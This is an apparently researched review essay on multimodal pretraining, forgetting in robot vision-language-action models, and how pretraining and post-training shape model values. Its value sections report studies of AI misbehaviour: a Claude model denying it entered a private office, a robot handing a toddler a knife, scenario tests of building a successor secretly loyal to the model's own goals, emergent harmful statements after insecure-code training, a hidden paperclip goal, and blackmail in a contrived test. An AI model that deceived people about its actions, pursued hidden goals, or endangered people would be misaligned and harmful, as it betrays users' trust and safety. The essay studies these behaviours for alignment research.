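The baseline model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. The others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data: video without words, images with captions from the web, or a mixture of both that also included recordings of navigation. Tong and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

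On held-out text from the same web collection as the training text, adding video did not hurt performance and may have helped slightly. Adding captioned images hurt the most, and the full mixture did slightly worse than text alone. On a less familiar collection of notes, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone, so the extra data may slightly reduce performance on text unlike the training text.

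Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions' wording causes the harm, since captions don't read like ordinary web text. Captions that a model had rewritten were even less like web text than the originals, and they worsened perplexity more. If they are right, the stilted, templated captions used to train sensor models such as SensorLM might damage a model's language more than the sensor readings themselves.

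The default video encoder in this experiment had been trained on images paired with text, so language had already influenced how it represented video. The lack of harm to text prediction doesn't seem to depend on that, since models that received raw pixels predicted text at least as well.

In a separate experiment, Tong and colleagues tested how much specialised data a model needs to predict the results of movement. The model receives four camera frames and a movement written as text, and predicts the next view. A planner then searches for a series of movements whose predicted final view looks most like a picture of the goal. With total training data fixed at 200 billion tokens, planning was nearly as good with 1 percent navigation data as with much larger shares, though 1 percent is still two billion tokens. General video was the most useful supplement to navigation data, probably because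 it also shows scenes from a moving camera. The result is evidence that video prepares a model for navigation, but it gives little indication of how much specialised data a model of heart rates or pumps would need.

### What text and images teach a model about each other

Adding text to training seems to improve a model's visual skills more than adding images improves its language skills. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a Meta-led study, kept image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and every measure of visual skill improved. The largest relative gains were on questions that need background knowledge and on reading text and charts inside images. Adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered language scores, which the Meta team also attributes to the wording of captions. Training the model to generate images had no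 consistent effect on its language.

The Meta team interprets the benefit from text as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of reality. One of the team's experiments weakens that interpretation. When the team replaced the web text with artificial text in which every word was a single letter repeated a few times, the model's image prediction improved more than it had with real text. Repeated letters contain no information about the world, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from how a second, easy task affects training. The gains on knowledge questions are easier to attribute to the text's content.

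The same study tested whether a model can use a concept in one task after learning it in another. The researchers generated pictures of simple objects and removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from all captions and questions, while keeping it in the task of drawing pictures from descriptions. The model then answered questions about yellow objects no better than a model that had never encountered yellow. But when both models later trained on questions about the missing colour or shape, the one that had learned to draw it improved faster. Its average accuracy during that training was 0.13 to 0.27 higher.

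Similarly, SensorLM's representations could separate activities that it couldn't match to their names. Putting sensor readings and text into the same network doesn't guarantee that the model can describe in words what it has learned from the readings. However, a model that had learned about size, number and position from captions and questions could use those concepts to some extent when drawing, without extra training.

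### Added data and replaced data

In Tong's main comparison, the models with video trained on twice as many tokens as the baseline. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding video to a fixed amount of text, which is relevant to a developer who has run out of text but not computing power. A developer with a fixed computing budget, however, has to drop some text to make room for other data, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from that text, even if the new data does no harm.

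*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests the effect of replacing text with captioning and image-generation data. It keeps the total at one trillion tokens and varies the share of text, splitting the rest equally between the other two.

| Share of text | Perplexity on text (lower is better) | Average score on 11 language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.08 |
| 70% | 15.68 | 46.99 |
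| 50% | 15.98 | 46.59 |
| 30% | 16.73 | 45.03 |
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.89 |

Cutting the share of text from 90 to 50 percent lowered the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token by about 3 percent. Cutting it from 90 to 10 percent lowered that probability by about 20 percent. So a developer could replace much of the text with a modest loss, but the loss grows steeply once text becomes scarce. Even the model with 10 percent text had 100 billion text tokens, and the image data came with human descriptions. The table therefore doesn't show what happens to a model that gets hardly any human language. It also covers only prediction and test scores, not values.

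Tong and colleagues also compared models trained with the same amount of computing. An ordinary network trained on images and text reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for one trained on text alone. If the computing total covers both kinds of data, images replaced part of the text without worsening perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with the Meta table. A mixture-of-experts network, where each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, did slightly worse with images (12.3) than without them (12.0).

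The pressure to replace text may grow with model size. Tong and colleagues estimate that as models grow, the ideal amount of image data rises faster than that of text. In an ordinary network, the ideal ratio of images to text would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at one billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models they trained, and the gap is smaller for mixture-of-experts networks, which many large models now use. Sensor readings may not follow the same curve, because a year of steady temperatures contains much less to learn than a year of video.

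### Early and late mixing

The Meta team also varied when images entered training. Each model trained on one trillion tokens, starting with 0 to 800 billion tokens of text alone and continuing with an even mix of text and images. Most visual skills declined steadily as the text-only stage got longer, while the benefit to language levelled off at around 600 billion tokens. Part of the decline came from training on fewer image tokens, since the model with the longest text-only stage had only a fifth as many as the model trained on the mix from the start.

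A larger experiment kept the amount of data equal. The researchers trained models with 13.5 billion parameters on two trillion tokens and withheld images from one of them until 60 percent of the way through. That model scored slightly lower than the one that had images throughout, averaging 40.66 against 41.42 on visual questions and 51.78 against 52.86 on language. Timing seems to matter, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

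The team studied what late mixing changes inside a network by giving models with different amounts of text-only training the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training. Models with a longer text-only stage had less active image-processing layers and drew less on the image when producing an answer. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model can often work out the answer from the words alone, so training puts little pressure on it to use the image. If sensor data behaves like images, a hospital model that learned text first might answer a nurse's question from the written notes and make little use of the heart trace.

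The team divided training into separate stages for text, image understanding and image generation, and tried all six orders. None of them, including those that started with images, matched joint training on visual tasks, even when the team mixed some earlier data into each later stage. This is some evidence against training a model on the physical world first and teaching it language afterwards, at least if the stages are completely separate.

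### How robot training overwrites what a model knew

Robotics provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a developer adds a new kind of data late in training. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and training it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control.

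A model that is trained further on only robot movements can lose its ability to answer questions about charts or road signs, because the loss doesn't penalise that change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Many designs also attach a new action module with random weights, and backpropagation carries corrections for its early, meaningless errors into the pretrained network. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a resulting failure in which a robot told to put a spoon in a bin ignored the instruction and picked up a piece of trash.

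A vision-language model trained further on robot data can seem to lose some of its earlier abilities entirely. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a well-known robot model, and the vision-language model it was built from. The vision-language model scored 42.5 on questions about text in photographs and 54.6 on questions about diagrams. OpenVLA scored zero on both, and on eight of the other ten benchmarks.

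A score of exactly zero probably overstates the loss of knowledge, since even random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. OpenVLA also scored zero on the English version of one benchmark but 43.0 on the Chinese version, against 55.7 for the original model. This pattern makes more sense if the model had mostly stopped producing answers in the expected form than if robot training had erased what it knew about images.

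### Four ways to limit the damage

The simplest way to protect a pretrained network's knowledge is to freeze the network and train only the new action module. Freezing preserves all of that knowledge, but a robot trained this way failed every attempt to fold shirts in tests by Driess and colleagues. Current vision-language models apparently don't represent enough of what a robot needs, so their weights have to change.

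Driess and colleagues instead block gradients from the action module, so the module can use the pretrained network's internal numbers but its errors don't change that network's weights. The pretrained network learns about movement through a separate task, predicting movements as discrete tokens, just as it predicts words. The robot followed instructions better than with ordinary training. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, the method scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 and 0.45 for two earlier models, each plus or minus 0.09. A model that didn't block these gradients needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform similarly at clearing a table.

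A second remedy is co-training, which mixes web images and text into the robot data so that forgetting them raises the loss. Driess and colleagues found it especially useful when the robot had to handle objects missing from its robot data. But it doesn't reliably preserve the ability to answer questions. In *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues tested π0.5, a robot model whose training included web data. Its accuracy on general questions about images was 8.2 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for the vision-language model it came from.

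The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. When Aissi and colleagues asked π0.5 to describe a scene, it produced relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" but no coherent sentence. It could probably still recognise a pan well enough to pick it up.

Hancock and colleagues changed the data to suit the model. They wrote robot movements as ordinary phrases, such as a command to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, so that the new data looked more like the old. They also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction:

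new weights = W + B × A

If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, it holds 16 million numbers. B and A can be thin grids of 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, which together hold only 128,000 numbers. This limits how much the correction can disturb what W already does. The resulting model kept at least 85 percent of the original model's score on nearly every benchmark.

Most of that retention came from the low-rank correction. A version that wrote movements in arbitrary tokens kept about as much knowledge but controlled the robot less well. Asked to pick up whatever lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, it succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the version that used ordinary phrases. But writing movements as language is slow, and each cycle of action took a median of 6.1 seconds. The robot could move its hand in any direction but not rotate it.

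Aissi and colleagues repair the model after robot training. They subtract the original weights from the robot model's weights and split the difference into separate patterns of change, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. The merged model adds back a chosen amount of each pattern:

merged weights = original weights + Σ αₖ × (pattern k)

Setting every α to 0 gives the original model, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model. A short optimisation finds values in between that preserve both skills. For π0.5, accuracy on image questions recovered to 48.7 percent while success on robot tasks hardly changed. A simple average of the two models' weights failed every robot task, so the choice of patterns matters.

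| Approach | Questions about images, before and after | Robot results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot training (OpenVLA) | 42.5 → 0 | Best of the models Hancock and colleagues compared on simple tasks |
| Co-training on web data (π0.5) | 53.8 → 8.2 | 88 to 96% success in simulation |
| Merging weights (π0.5) | 53.8 → 48.7 | 88 to 93% success in simulation |
| Actions as language, with low-rank adaptation | 68.9 → 64.9 | 60% on the cartoon task |
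| Blocking gradients, with co-training | Tested through instruction-following instead | 0.55 on DROID, against 0.49 and 0.45 |

The table can't be used to rank the remedies because the first and fourth rows use one question set, the middle two use another, and the base models differ. Merging looks best, but Aissi and colleagues tuned and tested the merged model's robot skills on the same family of simulated tasks. Merging also worked less well on an earlier model, π0-FAST, where accuracy on questions recovered only to 28.9 percent and robot success fell by about nine points.

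None of these results should be given too much weight on its own. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) graded claims from 185 papers on transfer in robotics. Most of the papers isolated what was supposed to transfer, but only 15 also reported how much their results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications.

### Why another study found little forgetting

A study from March 2026 seems to contradict all this. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes teaching robot models ten simulated tasks one after another. For each earlier task, the researchers measured:

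forgetting = success just after learning the task − success after learning later tasks

Two large pretrained models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, had forgetting scores of −0.02 and 0.03, averaged over tasks. The negative score means π0 improved slightly on old tasks. Three small models trained from scratch forgot much more, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.25.

These figures depend on replay, which means mixing stored examples from old tasks into the new training. The researchers had kept 20 percent of the old data. With 2 percent, forgetting in the large models rose to between 0.1 and 0.2. With no replay, it was between 0.56 and 0.76 on the two groups of tasks they tested, so the large models lost most of their earlier skills too.

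Another difference is that this study tested whether a model remembered old robot tasks after learning new ones, whereas Hancock's and Aissi's teams tested whether a robot model could still answer general questions. The old and new tasks mostly involved picking up and placing objects in similar scenes, and a model could easily keep those skills while losing its ability to answer questions. Across these studies, old abilities tend to survive when training keeps rehearsing them, although π0.5 shows that rehearsal doesn't always work.

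π0 also relearned forgotten robot skills quickly, regaining its best performance on an old task in 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps. Much of the skill must therefore still have been in the weights. This fits the suspicion that OpenVLA's zero scores partly reflect lost access to knowledge the model still had. Merging isn't further evidence for that, since it puts the original weights back.

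Learning from text first doesn't by itself protect what a model learned from it. If developers then train the model on sensor readings alone for a long time, they could overwrite much of that learning. None of these experiments tested whether values are more or less durable than the ability to answer questions about images.

### Language models that already control robots

Developers can also connect a general model to a robot without changing the model's weights. General models have become much better at controlling robots in recent months. Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave leading general models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

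*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, ranks general models first and second in robot skill, ahead of every system designed for robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

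These results count against the idea that a model needs huge amounts of sensor data to act in the physical world, but they don't show that text alone is enough. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that today's "language models" also work with other kinds of data. Their developers don't disclose all of the training data, which may include a good deal of video or robot data.

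Success also depends on how much of the movement the model has to produce. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller, a separate network that has already learned to move. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on another simulated benchmark, describes a similar split. Four general models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised controller at actions such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a general model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the prompt told it to hold the handle.

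Leaving the weights unchanged avoids forgetting, but good behaviour in text still may not carry over to a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the written versions. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often the models would fail in ordinary use. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which would explain how a model that knows not to give a child a knife could do so anyway. Misunderstanding can't explain why Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected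 that it had.

### How far this applies to plain sensor readings

The closest evidence on plain signals comes from an experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens each of text and images, and varied how complicated the images were. The table shows how text perplexity changed compared with training on the text alone.

| Images | Change in text perplexity (lower is better) |
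|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The Meta team's explanation is that only complicated data competes with text for space in the network. If so, steady temperatures or a sleeping person's heart rate should do little harm to a model's language. But the team's evidence comes from still images, and a solid colour has no sequence in time, so it is only loosely comparable to sensor readings.

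The benefit also depends on the network's design. Solid colours helped when text and images had separate feed-forward layers (which process each token on its own) but shared attention layers (which pass information between tokens). They raised perplexity by 0.272 when text and images shared every layer. Tong and colleagues' network for video also had separate layers, so a developer who added sensor readings to an ordinary language model without changing its design might see more harm than they found.

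A model can't learn anything about the world from a solid colour, so a better text score isn't evidence that it has learned anything from the other data. An unchanged text score doesn't show that the model has connected that data with the text, either.

Forgetting should carry over to numeric sensors, because it comes from how training adjusts weights and not from anything special about robots. The harm from replacing text should carry over too. The benefit of text for visual tasks is less likely to, since many of those tests require knowledge that people write down, or reading words in a picture. People rarely write about the vibrations of a particular pump, and time series models also match language models less closely than image models do.

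Robot models take in some numeric readings, such as the angles of the robot's joints. Driess and colleagues found that their method worked whether they supplied these as text or as continuous numbers, so getting numbers into such a model isn't the main obstacle. But in most of the robot recordings, a person was steering the robot toward a goal that someone had written down. Most sensor logs have no such description, and many reflect anyone's purpose only faintly.

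## Which of a model's values come from human text?

Pretraining and post-training both shape a model's values. Post-training can quickly change a model's answers on subjects its examples cover, while pretraining seems to matter more in situations those examples don't cover. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing one body of human text with another, and none of the experiments removes all human text.

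### Knowing, acting and being trainable

People who argue about a model's values often mean different things by "values". Suppose a woman promises her sister that she won't be late again, and then is late. A model knows what people value here if it can predict that the sister will be annoyed. It is disposed to act on that value if it avoids breaking promises when it manages someone's calendar, without being told to. It is easy to train towards the value if a few examples of kept promises also change its behaviour in cases the examples don't cover, such as returning borrowed money.

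A model can have one of these without the others. A con artist can understand trust without being trustworthy, and so could a model that has read a lot about con artists. Some evidence also suggests that training can change knowledge and disposition in different directions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well models predict what people do before and after post-training. The pretrained model predicted better in almost every direct comparison, though the average differences were small (effect sizes of 0.07 to 0.14). So post-training, which makes a model a better assistant, made it slightly worse at predicting people. The test covers behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of what people value, but it suggests that most of a model's knowledge of people is in place before post-training starts.

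### Models that differ only in what they read about AI

The cleanest experiment on disposition changed a small part of the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms, which cut about 9 percent of the data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about one percent of documents written by other models. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

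The researchers scored misalignment by giving each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The bad option is always tempting because it would help with many different goals. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model prefers the bad option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the answers.

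| Text about AI in training | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures is the better evidence. For each scenario in the first set, the fourth model had read an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI picked the right answer, so its low score there isn't surprising. It did just as well on the second set, which was drawn from a textbook that the synthetic documents never used, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

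A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the models with ordinary text and with extra bad examples were close to chance. It would be a stretch to say they had learned to be malicious. The model with little text about AI preferred the good option 69 to 78 percent of the time, despite having read almost nothing about how AI systems behave. One plausible explanation is that it drew on ordinary writing about how people ought to behave, but the experiment doesn't test this.

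All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The difference between the models remained. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it.

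These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the budget to train each one only once. The post-training left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers now use heavily. The test also can't separate a pretrained model's disposition from its knowledge, because its prediction of what an AI assistant would do is also its behaviour.

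### Putting values in from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to separating the two. They wrote a constitution (a list of principles) and had a language model add short first-person comments to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. Each comment applied the principles to the document's text up to that point. The comments totaled 2.7 billion tokens, about half a percent of the total. They trained one version of the model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end.

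The researchers tested both models on dilemmas that the comments never addressed. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report it or keep quiet so that patients still get the drug. The model with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the model with late comments ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models with no comments. The early model also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. With 1.7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion and a fifth of the data, the gap was only about 4 points.

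However, this advantage on the dilemmas appeared only if post-training used answers in the same style as the comments. With ordinary post-training, the model had apparently learned the values but did not apply them as an assistant. The researchers also tested removing every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The model that had read the comments early still cited the missing principles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while a model trained without comments never cited them.

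Tice and colleagues reached a different conclusion about timing. They found that inserting good examples in the last one percent of training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time with late examples and 13.2 percent with examples throughout. The tests may explain why the two teams disagree. Tice's documents describe AI systems in much the same situations as the test questions, and a model can learn that late in training. Minder's dilemmas require the model to extend general principles to unfamiliar cases, which may take more training. It's too early to say whether this explanation is right, because the evidence comes from only two teams, using different recipes and small models.

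### Reward models that keep their original leanings

Pretraining can also influence the reward models that developers use in post-training. A reward model is a language model that has learned, from pairs of answers ranked by people or other models, to give higher scores to the preferred kind of answer. Developers then train the assistant to get high scores. Those scores can depend on which language model the reward model started from, as well as on the rankings.

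In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's values depend partly on the pretrained model it was built on. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

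The researchers traced the difference back to the language models by comparing the probabilities that each gives to a word. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the score is:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The logarithms measure how much more likely one model is to use the word, and the first part discounts words that neither would use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40. The score is 0.225 × 2.08, or 0.47. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger ratio, but its score is almost zero. Across the whole vocabulary, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. "Love" ranked second among the tokens that distinguished Gemma from Llama, after a formatting symbol. A simpler comparison of probabilities showed the same split in versions of the two models that had only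 been pretrained.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same rankings and settings for both. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed the same. With about 100,000 pairs of answers or more, it mostly disappeared. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

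This experiment measures a disposition to score some answers above others, and how much training it takes to change that disposition. It provides less evidence about the effect of human text, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their training data and both learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The two models differ over freedom and love, which people also value and could disagree about. A model trained on little human text might not start with a preference for either, and nobody has measured how many rankings it would need to acquire one.

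### The evidence that post-training decides

Other studies give post-training a much larger role. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training, asking them 550 questions on 11 contested topics and using GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. On immigration, one Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38 when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability hardly changed, but its average probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

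The contrast comes from the datasets' example answers. About 72 percent of WildChat's answers on immigration were neutral, while 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions on the subject.

The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They suspected that the two answers in a typical pair express similar values and differ mainly in style. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite stances, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised one model's support on immigration by 0.53. A method that penalises departures from the earlier model still changed almost nothing.

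In October, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how thoroughly later training can replace an opinion. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and trained models on mixtures from all of one group's answers to all of the other's. They measured:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

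A model that matches Democrats on 120 questions, Republicans on 60 and neither on 20 has an agreement of 0.67. On questions that the training covered, a moderate majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. On other questions, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction but by less.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every model back to about 0.5, even those that had started entirely on one side. DPO kept more of the earlier opinion and sometimes needed a clear majority of opposing examples to cancel it. Some sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, never returned to balance. GRPO learns by comparing several of the model's own answers to a question, so it has almost nothing to learn from when they all agree.

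Models still showed the effects of their earlier political leaning after training had changed their answers. In one test, the researchers took models that now favoured Democratic answers and fine-tuned them towards Republican ones. After three stages of post-training, models that had once favoured Republican answers changed 83 percent of their Democratic answers, compared with 28 percent for models that had favoured Democratic answers from the start. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ in how easily someone could retrain them.

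Both studies measure the opinions a model expresses and how easily training changes them, but not what it would do with, for example, access to someone's bank account. Both also start from models already trained on a great deal of human text, and Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out. A few thousand examples can give a model a position on immigration partly because that earlier text already covered what immigration is and the usual positions on it.

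In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of two frontier-scale models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating at programming tasks and real users' prompts. This suggests that reinforcement learning adds little to these properties in Gemini, but the experiment can't show how much fine-tuning and pretraining each contributed, because every model had both.

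The fine-tuning examples may not be the whole explanation, either. A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Human text is unlikely to explain these traits by itself, because Gemini has them and other models trained on human text don't.

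The two sets of findings can be reconciled by comparing what the training examples covered. Bhatia's and Liu's teams trained models on examples about the topics they tested, or close to them. In Tice's experiment, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or offensive material, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Post-training included little about those situations, so the models' behavior there still depended on pretraining. If this is right, human text matters most in situations that developers didn't think to write examples about, which will always be most situations.

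### Why less human text might make alignment harder

The best argument for keeping human text starts from this reliance on pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. It must learn this because predicting the next line of a story requires some grasp of what the characters want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, training a model on an example answer makes it more like a character who would give that answer.

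This explains some otherwise strange results. If researchers train a model to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it, the model may start saying in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably unkind in other ways too. The same training doesn't have this effect if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because a decent person might write it as an exercise.

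The same mechanism could help developers. A few thousand examples of honest answers may be enough to make a model honest in many other situations, because human writing links honesty in one situation with honesty in others. A model pretrained mostly on vibrations and heart rates would learn fewer of these links. It might learn to answer honestly in the situations the examples cover and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Developers would have to cover far more situations directly or find another source of these links. Data on behaviour and body measurements might be one such source, since a model might infer some values from it.

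That last step is an inference, because Marks and colleagues discuss models trained on text, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Still, the most likely harm from losing human text is to how a model generalizes. A model could learn facts about human values later, from a fairly short description, but whatever makes it generalize sensibly from a small amount of training may be harder to replace.

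Only a toy experiment has varied pretraining exposure directly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses an artificial world with two versions of correct behaviour. The researchers varied how much of the second version appeared in pretraining, trained every model to follow the first, and then trained it towards the second on a single narrow task. With more of the second version in pretraining, the narrow training spread further to other tasks. Measured relative to the effect on the trained task, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The artificial world contains no human values, and the behaviour that spread was the unwanted kind. But the result fits the idea that early exposure determines how far later training spreads, whether the behaviour is wanted or unwanted.

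### Does knowing about kindness make a model kind?

Some people think that training on human text does little to give a model human values. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that such training makes human concepts more salient to a model, but denies that the model will therefore pursue "love" or "kindness" as people mean them. According to the page, training produces a tangle of drives, some of which may be loosely related to human concepts, but caring about the right thing in exactly the right way is a narrow target. The page compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare but still won't produce even that one act.

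The distinction between knowing and caring is fair, and Minder's experiment with ordinary post-training gives a small example of it. But the monkey example takes for granted how narrow the target is, which is the point in dispute. Tice's and Minder's results show that text can change what a model chooses as well as what it knows, at least on paper and in small models. They can't show that these choices would survive in a system much more capable than its developers, which is the case the book is concerned with. If the book is right, human text provides little protection, so switching to sensor data would lose little, though it wouldn't make the target any wider either.

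### Human text also teaches cruelty

Another reply is that people write a lot of terrible things. An automatic classifier rated 5.5 percent of the tokens in Minder's web text as harmful. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers supplied a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, one model continued with the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one invented population statistics. A neutral opening produced a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt raises the subject, but they show what a model can absorb from the respectable newspapers of the period.

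Modern text also contains bad examples. Marks and colleagues started one Claude model's response with an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal. The model filled in paperclips as the goal, almost certainly drawing on well-known stories about AI disasters. In Tice's experiment, removing most text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 percent.

A sensor log contains no insults or schemes, so a model trained on it would not see examples of them, but that would not make it honest or kind. A model may need to understand cruelty to avoid it reliably, and there is some evidence that a model benefits from reading about bad behaviour if the text also explains what is wrong with it. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and their good examples often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. When Minder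 and colleagues stopped a small model from learning to predict the harmful documents and trained it only on the comments about them, most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared.

### How much text would be enough?

Perhaps a developer could use mostly sensor data and add a little well-chosen text. The amounts of text in these experiments were small. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens of good examples near the end of training, less than a thousandth of the model's training data. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained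 about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the difference in scores may not be due to the format.

The advantage also disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning. Minder's early models held up better. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, they followed the constitution less well but kept their lead over the others, and mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what they had lost. A developer who planned to add months of sensor data after a short period of ethics training would probably need to keep repeating that training.

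More importantly, all of these small additions went into models trained on at least hundreds of billions of tokens of other human text. The model trained on the 3,000 documents about animals already knew what animals, suffering and institutions were. These results show that a little text can redirect a broadly trained model, but not that it can replace the broad training.

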